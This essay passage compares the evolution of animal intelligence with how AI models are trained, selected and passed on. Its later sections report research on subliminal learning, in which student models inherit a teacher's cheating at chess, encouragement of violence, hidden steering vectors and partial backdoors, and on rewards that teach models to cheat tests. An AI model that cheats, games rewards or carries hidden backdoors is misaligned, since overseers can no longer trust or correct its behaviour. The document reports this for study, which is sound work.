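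The Omniglot task with perfectly reliable labels was the one clear exception. The models still relied strongly on the prompt even when the environment never changed. Biologists would expect plasticity to disappear in such conditions because maintaining it takes resources. Ku and colleagues suggest that in-context learning may take a transformer almost no resources to maintain, or that memorising all the labels may be too hard to learn. In the berry model, when the cue is perfect, c is 0 and the world never changes, r − c and p are both 1, so the two strategies tie and something other than their success must determine which one prevails.

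Ku and colleagues argue that the deciding factor is how hard each strategy is to learn. They estimated this from the total loss that a model accumulated over training in conditions that strongly favoured one strategy. For Omniglot, in-context learning was easier to learn, because the model only has to find the matching image and copy its label, whereas in-weights learning means memorising 1,623 labels. For the sinusoid task, in-weights learning was easier, because the model can store one wave instead of developing a procedure for fitting any wave to ten points.

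The strategy that was easier to learn tended to appear first, even if it was not the better one in the long run. In very stable versions of Omniglot, models began by using the prompt and gradually moved to using their weights. In moderately stable versions of the sinusoid task, they began with their weights and moved to the prompt. To check that ease of learning was responsible, Ku and colleagues cut the number of Omniglot characters from 1,623 to 100, which made memorising much easier. The models then started by using their weights and switched to the prompt later.

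In the berry model, an animal bears the burden of its brain throughout its life, while the burden that Ku and colleagues measured occurs during training. In-context learning can therefore survive in a transformer under stable conditions that would tend to eliminate plasticity in an animal.

### How varied must the tasks be?

Learning from a prompt can still be a narrow skill. Ku and colleagues' models, for example, learned to read off waves or to copy labels. Other experiments test when such a skill extends to tasks the models weren't trained on.

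Goddard, Smith and colleagues (2025) trained transformers on linear rules in *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?* Each rule multiplies each of ten input numbers by its own coefficient and adds up the results. The prompt gave examples of a rule's inputs and outputs, and the model had to apply the same rule to a new input. Each rule corresponds to a direction in ten-dimensional space, so two rules are similar if the angle between their directions is small. Goddard and colleagues trained the models only on rules within a certain angle of one central direction, then tested them on rules from the whole space.

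Below about 120°, the models did well on new rules from the training region but worse on rules outside it. Above about 120°, they did about equally well everywhere, including on rules that pointed almost directly away from the centre of the training region. With noisy examples, this change happened at about 135°.

This is real generalisation, because a predictor designed to be ideal for the training region excludes every rule outside it. But it required very broad training. In ten dimensions, a region extending 120° from its centre contains about 94% of all directions, so only about 6% were new to the models. Partial generalisation appeared with much narrower training. Models trained within 45° of the centre, a region with less than 1% of all directions, did better on distant rules than the predictor designed for their training region.

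Specialisation also helped when the prompt contained only a few examples. The specialised models then made smaller errors on familiar kinds of rule than ordinary least squares, the standard general method for fitting linear rules, because their predictions in effect relied on the assumption that any new rule would resemble the old ones. Like the inborn preference for red berries, that assumption saves effort but misleads where it doesn't hold.

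The number of tasks matters as well as their spread. Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, trained two-layer transformers on sequences from a fixed set of Markov chains. A Markov chain generates a sequence by choosing each symbol with probabilities that depend only on the symbol before it. A model can memorise the chains in the set and work out which one produced the current sequence. Or it can estimate the probabilities from the sequence itself, which also works for chains it has never seen. Gibson and colleagues found evidence of two thresholds in the number of chains:

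- Below the lower threshold, the model memorises the chains and fails on new ones.
- Between the thresholds, it first learns the general method but later replaces it with memorisation.
- Above the upper threshold, it keeps the general method however long training continues.

They attribute the lower threshold to a race between two circuits inside the model, in which whichever forms first takes over. The upper threshold seems to reflect limited capacity, because beyond it the model cannot reliably store and retrieve the individual chains. Just below the upper threshold, the general method lasts for a time roughly proportional to 1/d², where d is the distance to the threshold, so halving the distance makes it last about four times as long.

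*In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) explains why a model would learn a general method even when memorising eventually gives a lower loss. It describes a trade-off between loss and complexity. Memorising fits the training tasks better, but it is a more complex solution, and each added task increases its complexity. Early in training, models favour the simpler general method. As evidence accumulates, the better fit of memorisation can outweigh its complexity. A mathematical model of this trade-off, with only three adjustable values, closely predicts the outputs of transformers in three different settings. It also correctly predicts that the time before a transformer switches to memorising grows more than proportionally with the number of tasks.

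Cagnetta and Christensen (2026), in *In-Context Learning Before Specialisation*, derive the timing from the data alone. They consider documents about D topics, where a topic is simply a set of probabilities for the K words in the vocabulary. The training set has N documents of T words each. A model that learns as efficiently as possible approaches the fully specialised solution with an average excess loss of about

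D(K − 1) / 2NT

The model therefore specialises only once the total number of training words, NT, is much larger than DK. With 512 topics, 32 words and documents of 128 words, this requires many more than 128 documents, and with ten times as many topics it requires many more than 1,280. The data needed to learn the general method does not depend on the number of topics, so having more topics widens the period in which the model handles new topics well. Once it specialises, its performance on new topics gets worse again. One-layer transformers followed these predictions closely.

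However, training on a wider range of tasks does not always improve a model's ability on other tasks. *Pretrain-Test Task Alignment Governs Generalization in In-Context Learning* (Letey, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues, 2025) calculates the errors of a simplified transformer whose training tasks have a different statistical structure from the tasks it faces later. Adding training tasks reduces the error when the two structures match well, but can increase it when they match badly. The paper's measure of this match also predicted how well ordinary transformers performed on linear rules.

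### From small models to frontier training

These experiments support a conditional form of the capability claim, that varied tasks and informative prompts can make training favour methods that work on new problems. How far this applies to *frontier models*, the most capable models at a given time, is much less certain. Ku and colleagues acknowledge that their tasks are deliberately simpler than the language large models train on. They also claim only that evolution and training solve a similar problem, not that both use the same mechanism.

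Some information in a large model's training data is more stable than other information. The capital of France is the same in almost every document that mentions it, so storing it in the weights makes sense. A character's name differs from story to story, and the model can get it from the story itself. If the results from small models carry over to large ones, training should favour in-weights learning for the capital and in-context learning for the character's name. A frontier model would then have a mixture of stored answers and flexible methods, and would be more general in some areas than in others.

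The thresholds are also hard to identify in real training data. Gibson and colleagues could count their Markov chains, and Goddard and colleagues could measure the angle between two rules, but there is no agreed way to count the tasks in a collection of books, websites and computer code, or to measure how different translation is from debugging. If small models generalise because they cannot store every task, a larger model might memorise what a smaller one had to work out. Developers would then need more varied data to keep the same pressure towards general methods. The small experiments cannot show whether variety has grown fast enough to do this.

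The meaning of "new" also differs. An unfamiliar linear rule is still a linear rule, and an unfamiliar Markov chain has the same structure as the others. Success on these is much weaker evidence of general capability than success on a different kind of problem would be. A more direct test would be to train several large models of the same size on the same amount of data, but with different degrees of task variety, and compare them on kinds of problem that none of them had seen. If more varied training improved results on these problems, and not only on variations of familiar tasks, the biological argument would have much stronger support.

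## What does general ability cost, and when does it pay?

Varied problems can make general ability useful, but whether selection favours it also depends on the resources it requires. In the berry model, even a learner with a good cue loses if learning takes too many resources. These demands may also explain why high intelligence is rare in nature, even though most animals would seem to benefit from a better memory or quicker learning.

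*The evolution of general intelligence* (Burkart, Schubiger and van Schaik, 2017) describes two main disadvantages of a larger brain. Brain tissue uses a lot of energy, especially in growing young, and a larger brain slows an animal's development. Selection favours slow development only if adults then live long enough to make up for it. If predators kill most adults regardless of how the adults behave, selection favours growing up quickly with a brain that uses less energy. Species in which other group members help to feed the young can evolve larger brains, because the mother does not have to supply all the food herself.

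A larger brain may also leave less energy for other organs. A human brain is about three times the size of a chimpanzee's, yet the two species use similar amounts of energy per kilogram at rest. The gut also uses a lot of energy, and it is much smaller in humans. According to the *expensive tissue hypothesis*, which generalises from this case, large brains can evolve only if other energy-intensive organs shrink. But humans and chimpanzees differ in many other ways, so the comparison cannot show that a smaller gut freed the energy for a larger brain.

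### Guppies bred for larger brains

The biologist Alexander Kotrschal and his colleagues tested such trade-offs directly in the guppy breeding experiment that Cauchoix and Chaine discuss. *Brain size affects female but not male survival under predation threat* (Kotrschal, Buechel and colleagues, 2015) describes the method. The researchers could weigh a brain only after killing the fish, so they let each pair produce at least two broods first. They then compared each parent's brain weight with the weight expected for its body length. In each of three populations of 75 pairs, they bred one line from the offspring of the 15 pairs with the largest brains for their body length, and another from the offspring of the 15 pairs with the smallest. They repeated the selection in each generation.

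The gap in relative brain size grew from 9% after two generations to 13.8% in a sample of males from the third. *Brain size does not predict learning strategies* reports a gap of 15.4% by the fifth generation, with a difference of 11.9% in the number of neurons. This steady growth resolves much of Cauchoix and Chaine's doubt about the early result. Kotrschal and colleagues estimate the heritability of brain size at about 0.63.

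The drawbacks appeared quickly. Large-brained fish had fewer offspring and smaller guts (8% smaller in females and 20% in males). *The effect of brain size evolution on feeding propensity, digestive efficiency* (Kotrschal, Corral-Lopez and colleagues, 2015) also reports that large-brained females grew more slowly during their first ten weeks, though the lines did not differ in body size at two years. Slow early growth matters because a guppy's survival and age at first breeding depend heavily on its size.

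The fish might have made up for a smaller gut by eating more or digesting food better. Kotrschal and colleagues found no significant difference in either, but the evidence is thin. Large-brained females ate an average of 46.7 pellets per feeding and small-brained females 37.4, with a standard error of 7.3 for each, so the experiment could easily have missed a real difference. The digestion test relied on only 12 measurements.

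### Did the larger brains make the fish cleverer?

The main evidence that larger brains improved cognition came from a learning task. Researchers placed a card with two symbols at one side of a tank and a card with four at the other, and put food beside only one of them. After training, they removed the food and recorded which card each fish swam to first. Large-brained females chose correctly more often than small-brained ones.

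The biologists Susan Healy and Candy Rowe doubted that this showed better learning. Kotrschal, Rogell and colleagues (2013), in *The benefit of evolving a larger brain*, replied to each of their objections:

- **Small-brained fish might not have fed during training, and so had no chance to learn.** Kotrschal and colleagues answered that the fish received no other food and that all of them fed every day.
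- **Large-brained fish might have liked four symbols from the start.** Untrained fish from the same lines showed no significant preference.
- **Large brains might make fish hungrier and so give them more practice.** In another experiment, large-brained females were no more eager to eat an unfamiliar food.
- **The symbols changed size between training and testing.** The researchers did this deliberately, so that fish could not succeed by remembering size instead of number. It might explain a failure to find a difference, but not the difference they found.
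- **Large-brained fish might simply notice visual signals more.** Kotrschal and colleagues replied that a shift from smell to sight should have enlarged the visual part of the brain relative to the rest, and it had not.

The answers to the first and fourth objections are convincing. The others are weaker because they rely partly on comparisons that found no difference. The hunger test, for example, used only 24 fish, and a shift in attention might not change the relative size of a brain region.

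Later experiments gave mixed results. *A larger brain confers a benefit* (Kotrschal, Corral-Lopez and colleagues, 2014) reports that large-brained males learned the route through a maze faster than small-brained males when the reward was access to a female instead of food. This makes hunger a less plausible explanation for the large-brained fish's advantage. But in a test of 96 seventh-generation females, in which researchers repeatedly switched which of two choices earned a reward, brain size did not predict the fish's learning strategies. Larger brains seem to help with some kinds of learning and not others, which is less than a gain in general ability.

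To find out whether the benefit extended to survival, Kotrschal and colleagues put 800 adult guppies into each of six artificial streams, with equal numbers of each sex and brain size. Seven weeks later they added a pike cichlid, a natural predator of guppies, to each stream. After another 13 weeks, the estimated shares still alive were as follows:

| | Large-brained | Small-brained |
|---|---|---|
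| Females | 50.2% | 43.6% |
| Males | 38.3% | 40.0% |

The difference between the two groups is statistically significant for females but not for males. Large-brained males are more colourful, which attracts mates but makes them easier for predators to see. Their visibility may have cancelled any advantage from better learning.

The design also removed most of the disadvantages of a larger brain. The fish had nearly as much food as they could eat, so a smaller gut mattered little. They started as adults, so slow early growth could not harm them, and the researchers counted survivors without comparing how many young each group produced. A benefit of 6.6 percentage points in these conditions does not show that larger brains would be an advantage overall in the wild. The anthropologist Leslie Aiello, who helped to develop the expensive tissue hypothesis, said in National Geographic's *Scientists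 breed smarter fish but reveal the costs of big brains* that she was wary of extending the results beyond guppies.

### Do cleverer animals leave more descendants?

Studies of differences within natural populations can measure a trait's net effect, because if the trait helps in one way and harms in another, only the balance should affect survival or reproduction. Madden, Ellis and colleagues (2025), in *How does cognition determine an individual’s fitness?*, reviewed 45 such studies, covering 26 species. Each study tested the cognitive performance of individual animals and then recorded a measure of their fitness, such as survival to the next year or the number of young raised. Together they reported 211 relationships between performance and fitness.

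Of these, 149 (71%) were not statistically significant. Among the significant results, better performance went with higher fitness in 48 cases and lower fitness in 14. Most of the significant results held only in limited circumstances, such as for one sex or age group.

Madden and colleagues had planned a *meta-analysis*, which combines the sizes of effects from many studies and gives more weight to the more precise ones. After examining the data, they doubted that this would be reliable, so they counted significant and non-significant results instead. This method, called vote counting, is weak because a non-significant result can mean that no effect exists or that the study was too small to detect it. If all 211 relationships were real but each test had only a 30% chance of detecting its relationship, about 148 would come out non-significant, almost exactly the number in the review. Vote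 counting also treats tiny and large effects alike if both are significant.

However, larger studies were less likely to report a significant relationship, which counts against this optimistic reading. If the effects were real and small studies had missed them, larger studies should have found them more often. Journals may have been more willing to publish small studies that found a significant relationship, or researchers may have searched their data for a subgroup with a significant result. None of the 45 studies had registered its hypotheses in advance, which would have guarded against such searching.

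The review also compared abilities of different breadth. Of the relationships it covered, 147 involved *specific* abilities, such as short-term spatial memory, 47 involved *broad* ones, such as problem-solving, and only 17 involved *general* scores that combine several tests. In a statistical model that adjusted for sample size and other factors, the estimated chance of a significant result was 34% for broad abilities and about 9% for specific ones. The abstract describes relationships as more likely for "general, rather than specific" abilities, but the analysis found no clear difference between the general scores and either of the other groups. Broad tests may do better simply because they draw on many skills, any of which could affect fitness.

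In *Cognitive performance is linked to survival in free-living African striped mice*, Rochais, Schradin and Pillay (2023) gave a series of tests to 143 wild mice from one population in a South African semi-desert, then recorded which ones survived the dry season. Mice that were better at solving problems and at holding back an ineffective response to food were more likely to survive. A combined score for general intelligence did not predict survival. The problem-solving result fits the review's result for broad abilities, since problem-solving is one of them, but the study does not support the idea that selection acts on a single general ability.

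### General intelligence or specialised modules?

The mouse result bears on a long dispute about how animal minds work. On one view, a mind is a collection of *modules*, each evolved to solve one recurring problem. For example, a bird that hides food for the winter may have an excellent memory for locations without being clever in other ways. On the other view, some animals also have a general intelligence they can apply to many problems, including new ones.

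The evolution of modules is easier to explain than that of general ability. Modules need little brain tissue and produce useful behaviour directly, whereas general ability needs more and helps only if an animal learns something useful with it. An animal without built-in guidance also has to work out which sights and sounds matter and choose among a huge number of possible responses, in time to avoid predators. But modules evolve only for problems that an animal's ancestors faced repeatedly. *Brains, innovations, tools and cultural transmission* gives the example of winter after winter killing the birds that fail to store food.

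Burkart and colleagues argue that social learning made the benefits of general ability outweigh its drawbacks. A young ape that watches its mother does not have to find out by itself which foods are edible or which sticks make good tools, so it gains more useful skills from the same brain. They prefer this *cultural intelligence* hypothesis to the idea that large brains evolved directly for coping with unpredictable conditions. Large-brained birds and mammals do settle more successfully in new places, but many species should benefit from that, so it does not explain why only some evolved large brains. Octopuses are difficult for the cultural hypothesis to explain, since they solve new problems despite short lives and little contact with their parents.

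The evidence for general intelligence in animals comes mainly from correlations. People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others. *Factor analysis* is a statistical method for finding a small number of underlying variables that could account for such correlations. In human test scores, it typically finds one general factor, called *g*, that accounts for about 40% of the variation. Burkart and colleagues report that *g* accounts for 30% to 40% in mice. The results for chimpanzees conflict. An analysis of 106 animals found separate factors instead of a general one, while a later study of 99 found a general factor with a heritability of about 0.53.

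Several critics deny that such a factor reveals a general ability. Shuker, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *General intelligence does not help us understand cognitive evolution*, argue that general intelligence is a statistical abstraction and not a cognitive trait, so a pattern in test scores cannot show how the mind works or how it evolved. Arden and Zietsch (2017), in *An all-positive correlation matrix is not evidence of domain-general intelligence*, make a similar objection. For comparison, people who run fast also tend to jump far, partly because health and training help with both, but this does not show that the body has an organ for general athletics. Separate mental processes could likewise produce correlated scores if they depended on the same nutrition, or if improvement in one helped the others develop.

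Burkart and colleagues accept that g needs independent confirmation and point to experiments that go beyond correlation. For example, training the working memory of mice improved their general scores, largely by sharpening their attention. This is better evidence than correlation alone that the tests draw on a real shared ability. But that ability could be attention, which is much narrower than the ability to reason about new problems.

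The two sides may also disagree more about terms than about conclusions. In *Of mice and men, nature and nurture, and a few red herrings*, Hauser (2017) objects to treating minds as either modular or general, and to assuming that modules must be inflexible. Burkart and colleagues themselves conclude that animal minds contain both modular and general abilities. They add that a skill acquired through general learning, such as an experienced chess player's, can become fast and automatic with practice and then look just like an inborn module.

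### A general factor in benchmark scores

Researchers have applied the same statistics to language models, using scores on *benchmarks*, or standard sets of test questions. *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (Burnell and colleagues, 2023) analysed the results of 29 models on 27 tasks and found three factors, which it interpreted as reasoning, comprehension and core language modelling. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) found a more dominant single pattern, with one component accounting for nearly 80% of the variation among the models and benchmarks it studied.

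The athletics objection applies especially strongly to these studies because models differ enormously in size and training data. A model with a hundred times the training compute of another will usually beat it at translation, arithmetic and programming alike. So although the general factor looks stronger here than in humans or mice, it could reflect how much developers spent, even if each model used a separate mechanism for each task. In this respect, the studies are more like comparing mice with apes than comparing mice with one another.

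The correlations still matter for selection, because developers who choose the model with the best score in mathematics will probably also get one that is above average in law. However, a correlation across many models does not guarantee that improving one skill in a particular model will improve the rest. In the experiment by Hoy and colleagues, evolution strategies raised a model's score for following instructions but lowered its score for general knowledge. A better test of the general factor would compare models that cost the same to train and check whether those that did well on one kind of task still did well on others.

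### Who pays for a general model?

Every guppy has to grow a brain from its own resources, whereas the costs of an AI model fall on different people at different times. The developer pays once per model for *training compute*, the computing work that sets the weights. Running the finished model, known as *inference*, costs money every time. Business customers usually pay for inference according to how much text the model reads and writes, but the developer bears the cost of free users and of heavy users on a fixed subscription. Larger models and longer reasoning also make users wait longer.

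The balance shifts towards generality for AI because a developer can spread the cost of training one model over millions of customers with different needs, while an animal can use its brain only for the problems it meets itself. A hospital, a bank and a games studio can all use the same model without paying to build it from scratch.

A specialist has to justify its own development cost. Suppose a company could build one for F dollars. If the general model costs g dollars per task and the specialist costs s, the specialist saves money once the number of tasks, n, satisfies

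n > F / (g − s)

With F = $50,000, g = 1 cent and s = 0.1 cents, the company breaks even after about 5.6 million tasks, which is a small number for a search engine but a very large one for a law firm. But if the specialist makes one extra error in every hundred tasks and each error costs a dollar to fix, the errors cost 1 cent per task, more than the 0.9 cents the company saves.

Prices also fall quickly. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach and colleagues, November 2025) estimated that the price of a given level of benchmark performance had been falling five- to tenfold per year. Gundlach and colleagues attributed about a threefold fall per year to better algorithms, after allowing for cheaper hardware and competition between sellers. If both prices in the example fell tenfold, the specialist would still be ten times cheaper, but it would save only 0.09 cents per task. Breaking even would take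 about 56 million tasks, unless the specialist had also become cheaper to build.

Gundlach and colleagues also point out that much of the progress on difficult benchmarks has come from models that cost more to run. So a given level of ability is getting cheaper, while the highest level available can remain expensive. Falling prices alone give customers with routine tasks little reason to pay for the best model.

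### Where specialists win

Belcak and colleagues (2025) argue in *Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI* that many AI agents waste money by using a large model for every step. Agents often repeat a few narrow operations, such as turning a request into a command with a fixed format. They estimate that a model with 7 billion parameters is 10 to 30 times cheaper to run than one with 70 to 175 billion. After examining three open-source agent systems, they also estimated that small models could handle between 40% and 70% of the calls to a language model, though they did not base these figures on working replacements. Several of the paper's researchers work at the chip company NVIDIA, which does not obviously benefit when customers use less computing power.

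Specialisation helps less when a task is hard and general models are improving quickly. OpenAI built a system called o1-ioi for the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics, a programming contest for school students. It combined a model given extra training in programming with hand-written strategies for generating and choosing solutions. *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (OpenAI, 2025) reports that it placed in the 49th percentile under contest rules. A later general-purpose model, o3, reached the gold-medal standard on the same problems without hand-written strategies. Because o3 was also a newer model with more training, the comparison does not isolate the effect of generality, but it shows how soon progress in general models can make a specialised system's extra engineering unnecessary.

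Distillation can pass some of a large model's ability to a smaller one that costs less to run. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, tested this in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). R1, the company's large reasoning model, solved 79.8% of the problems in a difficult American mathematics competition. A model with 32 billion parameters, about a twentieth of R1's total, solved 72.6% after training on R1's outputs. When DeepSeek trained a model of the same size with large-scale reinforcement learning instead, it solved only 47.0%.

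A compound system can send easy requests to a cheap model and hard ones to an expensive model. If the cheap model costs a tenth as much per request and handles 80% of requests, the average cost is 28% of what it would be with the expensive model alone. If the system misjudges how hard a request is, it either pays for ability it doesn't need or gets a poor answer from the cheap model. An animal can't switch like this, because it has to feed its whole brain even when its problems are easy.

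Cost therefore favours narrow systems for tasks that are frequent, stable and easy to check, such as sorting invoices or detecting spam. It favours general models where requests vary, where each kind of task is too rare to justify building a separate system, or where a mistake costs far more than the computing power. Learning beats a fixed response in animals under similar conditions.

Developers may still be under pressure to build general models even when customers save money by using smaller ones. DeepSeek's small model was cheap to run because another model had already learned to solve the problems. If most companies moved their routine work to distilled specialists, they would buy less inference from large general models, but someone would still have to train the models those specialists learn from. Selection for general capability could then remain strong among those few models, even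 if it were weak among the systems people use every day.

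## What do AI models inherit from earlier models?

Selection among the few models that others learn from has a lasting effect only if later models inherit what made the chosen ones successful. In animals, learning ability is often only weakly heritable. In *Heritability and correlations among learning and inhibitory control traits* (2020), Langley, Adams and colleagues tested more than 450 pheasants over four generations. They raised the chicks without parents in identical pens, so that differences in upbringing would not look like inherited ones, and used DNA to work out which birds were related. Heritability was between 0.17 and 0.23 for learning which of two wells held food and for reaching around a transparent barrier instead of pecking at it, but only 0.09 for remembering which of ten wells held food.

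Under the breeder's equation, traits with heritability this low evolve slowly. At a heritability of 0.09, chicks inherit less than a tenth of their parents' advantage.

An ability can also be stable in an individual without being passed on to its young. *Repeatability and heritability of inhibitory control performance in wild toutouwai (Petroica longipes)* reports that these New Zealand birds performed fairly consistently from one year to the next, although the heritability estimates for four tasks were between 0.05 and 0.11, and none was clearly above zero. But results vary by species and ability. *The evolutionary puzzle of cognition*, a review of such studies, describes spatial memory as highly heritable in wild mountain chickadees, which store food.

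Heritable differences do not guarantee improvement either. Nepoux, Babin and colleagues crossed 12 inbred lines of fruit flies in every combination (*Quantitative genetics of learning ability and resistance to stress in Drosophila melanogaster*, 2015). The lines differed in how well they learned to avoid an odour, mostly because of genetic effects that selection could act on. Good learners were no worse at surviving infection or poor food, although the experiment could reliably detect only fairly strong correlations. Nothing the researchers measured explained why flies had not evolved to learn better.

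### Copied and fine-tuned weights

An exact copy of a model's weights preserves every ability and motive, including those the developer does not know about, but the copy may behave differently if it has different instructions or tools. Developers also make *quantized* copies, which store each weight with less precision to save memory. These usually lose a little accuracy but do not need to be retrained.

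Fine-tuning starts from the parent's weights, and in the experiment by Hoy and colleagues, reinforcement learning barely changed most of them or the model's scores on tests of other abilities. Motives may be inherited less reliably, because developers often fine-tune a model to change how it behaves, and can also do so by accident. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Jan Betley and colleagues in which fine-tuning on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, made models behave badly in many other situations.

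### A family tree of nearly two million models

Developers publish many of their fine-tuned models on the platform Hugging Face, where they can name the model each one started from. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) used these records to build family trees from 1.86 million models. Some trees were nearly 40 generations deep. One of IBM's Granite models had 146 descendants, including 18 direct children, but only two of those children had children of their own. Models therefore differ greatly in how many descendants they leave.

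Laufer and colleagues treated each model's metadata, labels such as its licence, languages and task, as its DNA. To measure how similar two models were, they counted the terms in each one's metadata, gave more weight to rare terms, and calculated how closely the weighted counts matched. They sampled pairs of models with different family relationships and compared their similarity with that of random pairs.

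Relatives were much more alike than random pairs, but siblings were usually more alike than parent and child. Random mutation would produce the opposite. Suppose that a parent has 100 labels and each child changes 10 of them at random. A child then shares 90 labels with its parent but only about 81 with a sibling. If 8 of the 10 changes are the same in every child, a child still shares 90 labels with its parent but about 96 with a sibling. Laufer and colleagues conclude that changes between generations are frequent and tend to go in the same direction:

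| Trait | Typical change from parent to child |
|---|---|
| Licence | Changes in 15% of cases, mostly from commercial or restrictive licences to ones that allow freer use |
| Task | Changes in 23% of cases, often from basic text processing towards translation or text generation, and then classification |
| Languages | From many languages to a few, especially English |
| Documentation | Falls to about half the length, and more often consists of automatically generated text |

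Some of the licence changes may break the parent model's licence. Laufer and colleagues suggest that pressure from the market and from other developers outweighs the fear of legal action.

However, comparing parent models with their children measures the change that occurs in transmission, which is the last term of the Price equation, rather than selection. Showing that selection favours English-only models would require evidence that they have more descendants than multilingual models. The shift towards English could occur without selection, because people who fine-tune a model tend to want it for English.

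Labels also don't reliably show what a model can do. A model whose developer lists only English may still be able to process its parent's other languages. No label records whether a model seeks power, so the family trees cannot show how faithfully motives pass from parent to child.

### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Distillation can pass on abilities well even when the student is much smaller, as DeepSeek's results showed. It can also pass on traits that the training data never mentions. Alex Cloud, Minh Le and colleagues reported this effect in 2025 and called it *subliminal learning*. A typical experiment has four steps:

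1. Researchers instruct a teacher model to love owls, then ask it to continue sequences of numbers.
2. They delete every answer that contains anything other than correctly formatted numbers.
3. They fine-tune a student on the remaining answers. The student starts as a copy of the same base model as the teacher, but without the instruction to love owls.
4. They ask the student to name its favourite animal.

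In the study by Cloud and colleagues, student models whose GPT-4.1 teacher favoured owls chose the owl more than 60% of the time, compared with 12% for students whose teacher had no favourite. These figures come from EFE's *Los modelos de IA pasan «subliminalmente» rasgos no deseados*, a news report on the study's publication in *Nature*. Teachers also passed on harmful tendencies. Their students encouraged crime and violence even after the researchers removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666, from the training data.

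The effect occurred mainly when teacher and student came from the same base model. This may be because the same weights produce both words and numbers, so a change that makes "owl" more likely also makes certain numbers more likely. Training a copy of the base model on those numbers can then make "owl" more likely. In a model with different weights, "owl" would be linked to other numbers.

In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) tested traits more complex than a favourite animal. They trained a teacher to count letters in a text, and trained its student on the teacher's answers to unrelated instructions. In another experiment, they altered a teacher's internal activity so that it cheated at a computer chess game, for example by overwriting the position on the board, and trained its student only on number sequences.

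| Trait | Original model | Student | Teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct letter counts | 27.3% | 59.8% | 95.2% |
| Chess games with attempted cheating | 10.9% | 58.3% | Nearly 100% |

In each case, the student acquired about half of the difference between the original model and the teacher. The training methods differed, so this does not show that abilities and motives pass on equally well. For chess, the student learned from the teacher's probabilities for each possible next number, which contain more information than the numbers the teacher chose. Dubiński and colleagues also report partial transfer of a *backdoor*, a behaviour that appears only in response to a particular trigger.

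A student from a different base model, trained on the letter-counting teacher's answers, got 9.5% of the counts right, about the same as before training. It could learn the task, since direct training raised its score to 80.9%. However, a difference in base model may not always prevent transfer. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) cites recent work in which traits passed between different models when the teacher's data covered a wide range of subjects.

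### How reliable is subliminal inheritance?

Nief and colleagues consider the effect a fragile by-product of *LoRA*, a form of fine-tuning that saves computing resources by freezing a model's weights and training a small addition to them. They found that the effect was strongest when the addition was of moderate size, and that it disappeared when they fine-tuned all the weights. The effect also depended on the prompt. One student model mentioned wolves in 50.4% of its answers about its favourite animal when the test used the same background instructions as its training. Without those instructions, it mentioned them in 12.9%, not far above the original model's 8.9%.

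This objection also applies to the later successes, because Dubiński and colleagues used LoRA for all their students. However, Nief and colleagues studied small open models, while Cloud and colleagues found their strongest effects in OpenAI's models, and OpenAI does not disclose its fine-tuning method. So it is unclear how much subliminal inheritance occurs when a large company distils a model for sale. The amount of data would not be an obstacle, because experiments usually need tens of thousands of generated examples (*Why Subliminal Learning Needs So Much Data*, 2026), which is very little by commercial standards.

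The transfer is also imprecise. In *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026), student models sometimes acquired a trait similar to the teacher's more strongly than the teacher's own trait. For instance, a teacher that prefers emerald might produce a student that prefers another shade of green.

It is uncertain whether a student of this kind inherits a motive at all. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) points out that if a teacher loves owls and its student then talks about owls, the student may have acquired the teacher's preference or only the concept of an owl. The chess experiment is better evidence of an inherited motive because the student acted rather than just naming a favourite, but cheating at one game is very different from seeking power in general.

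A student may also inherit traits that do not show in its answers. Researchers can give a teacher a trait by adding a *steering vector*, a fixed list of numbers, to its internal activity. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) reports that students learned the teacher's vector for every trait tested, even when the trait did not show in what they wrote. Similarly, an animal can carry and pass on a recessive gene without showing the trait. If the result holds more widely, testing a student's behaviour may not be enough to identify what it has inherited.

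### Text, code and training recipes

Models also learn from earlier models' writing without anyone planning it, because much of the text online now comes from AI. Worked solutions in this text can teach an ability, and examples of a behaviour can teach that behaviour. A later model could pick up a flattering tone this way, even from a model it shares no weights with. Hidden traits should pass less easily, since most of the text will come from models with a different base model.

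Rare knowledge is likely to be lost most often. Suppose a fact should appear in one of every 10,000 documents, and a model writes 5,000 documents for its successor to learn from. Even if the model reproduces the fact at the right rate, the chance that none of the documents contains it is (1 − 1/10,000)^5,000, or about 61%. This is analogous to genetic drift in biology. Developers can prevent the loss by keeping the original human text in the training data.

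A successor may have entirely new weights and still resemble its predecessor, because its developers reuse code, data and training methods. Laufer and colleagues' family trees leave out this kind of inheritance. Two Qwen1.5 models from the Chinese company Alibaba appear unrelated in the trees because each is a separate base model, although they differ mainly in size.

A training recipe that produced a capable model will probably do so again, and more computing power often makes the result better. The recipe can also recreate a model's motives, even though it doesn't contain them. If a reward for high test scores taught one model to cheat, the same reward may teach its successor to cheat too. This is like the biological resemblance between generations raised in the same conditions, which Langley and colleagues took care to separate from genetic inheritance. Changing the reward can therefore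 remove the tendency from the next model, even if developers never find where it was stored in the last one.

### Acquired traits, redesign and exact copies

AI models routinely inherit what earlier models learned in training, because that learning is stored in the weights and developers copy those weights. What a model learns from a prompt is lost when the conversation ends, unless developers save the record and train a later model on it. By contrast, a blacksmith's children do not inherit the muscles he built up at work. The French naturalist Jean-Baptiste Lamarck thought that animals could pass on traits they acquired during their lives, but biologists now largely reject this as an explanation of evolution.

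Developers can also make changes that natural selection cannot. They can bring back a version from two years ago, or merge the weights of two models developed separately. If they notice a fault, they can train against it without waiting for a variant that happens to lack it. A trait can therefore spread or vanish in one generation without any differences in fitness, so a rapid change in AI models is weaker evidence of selection than the same change would be in wolves.

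Exact copying makes selection faster if there is something to select from. The breeder's equation can also take the form

R = i h²σ

where σ is the standard deviation of the trait among the candidates, and i is how many standard deviations the chosen ones lie above the average. For the best of ten candidates drawn from a normal distribution, i averages about 1.54. The values of h² and σ below are only illustrations:

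| Candidates | h² | σ | Expected gain (R) |
|---|---|---|---|
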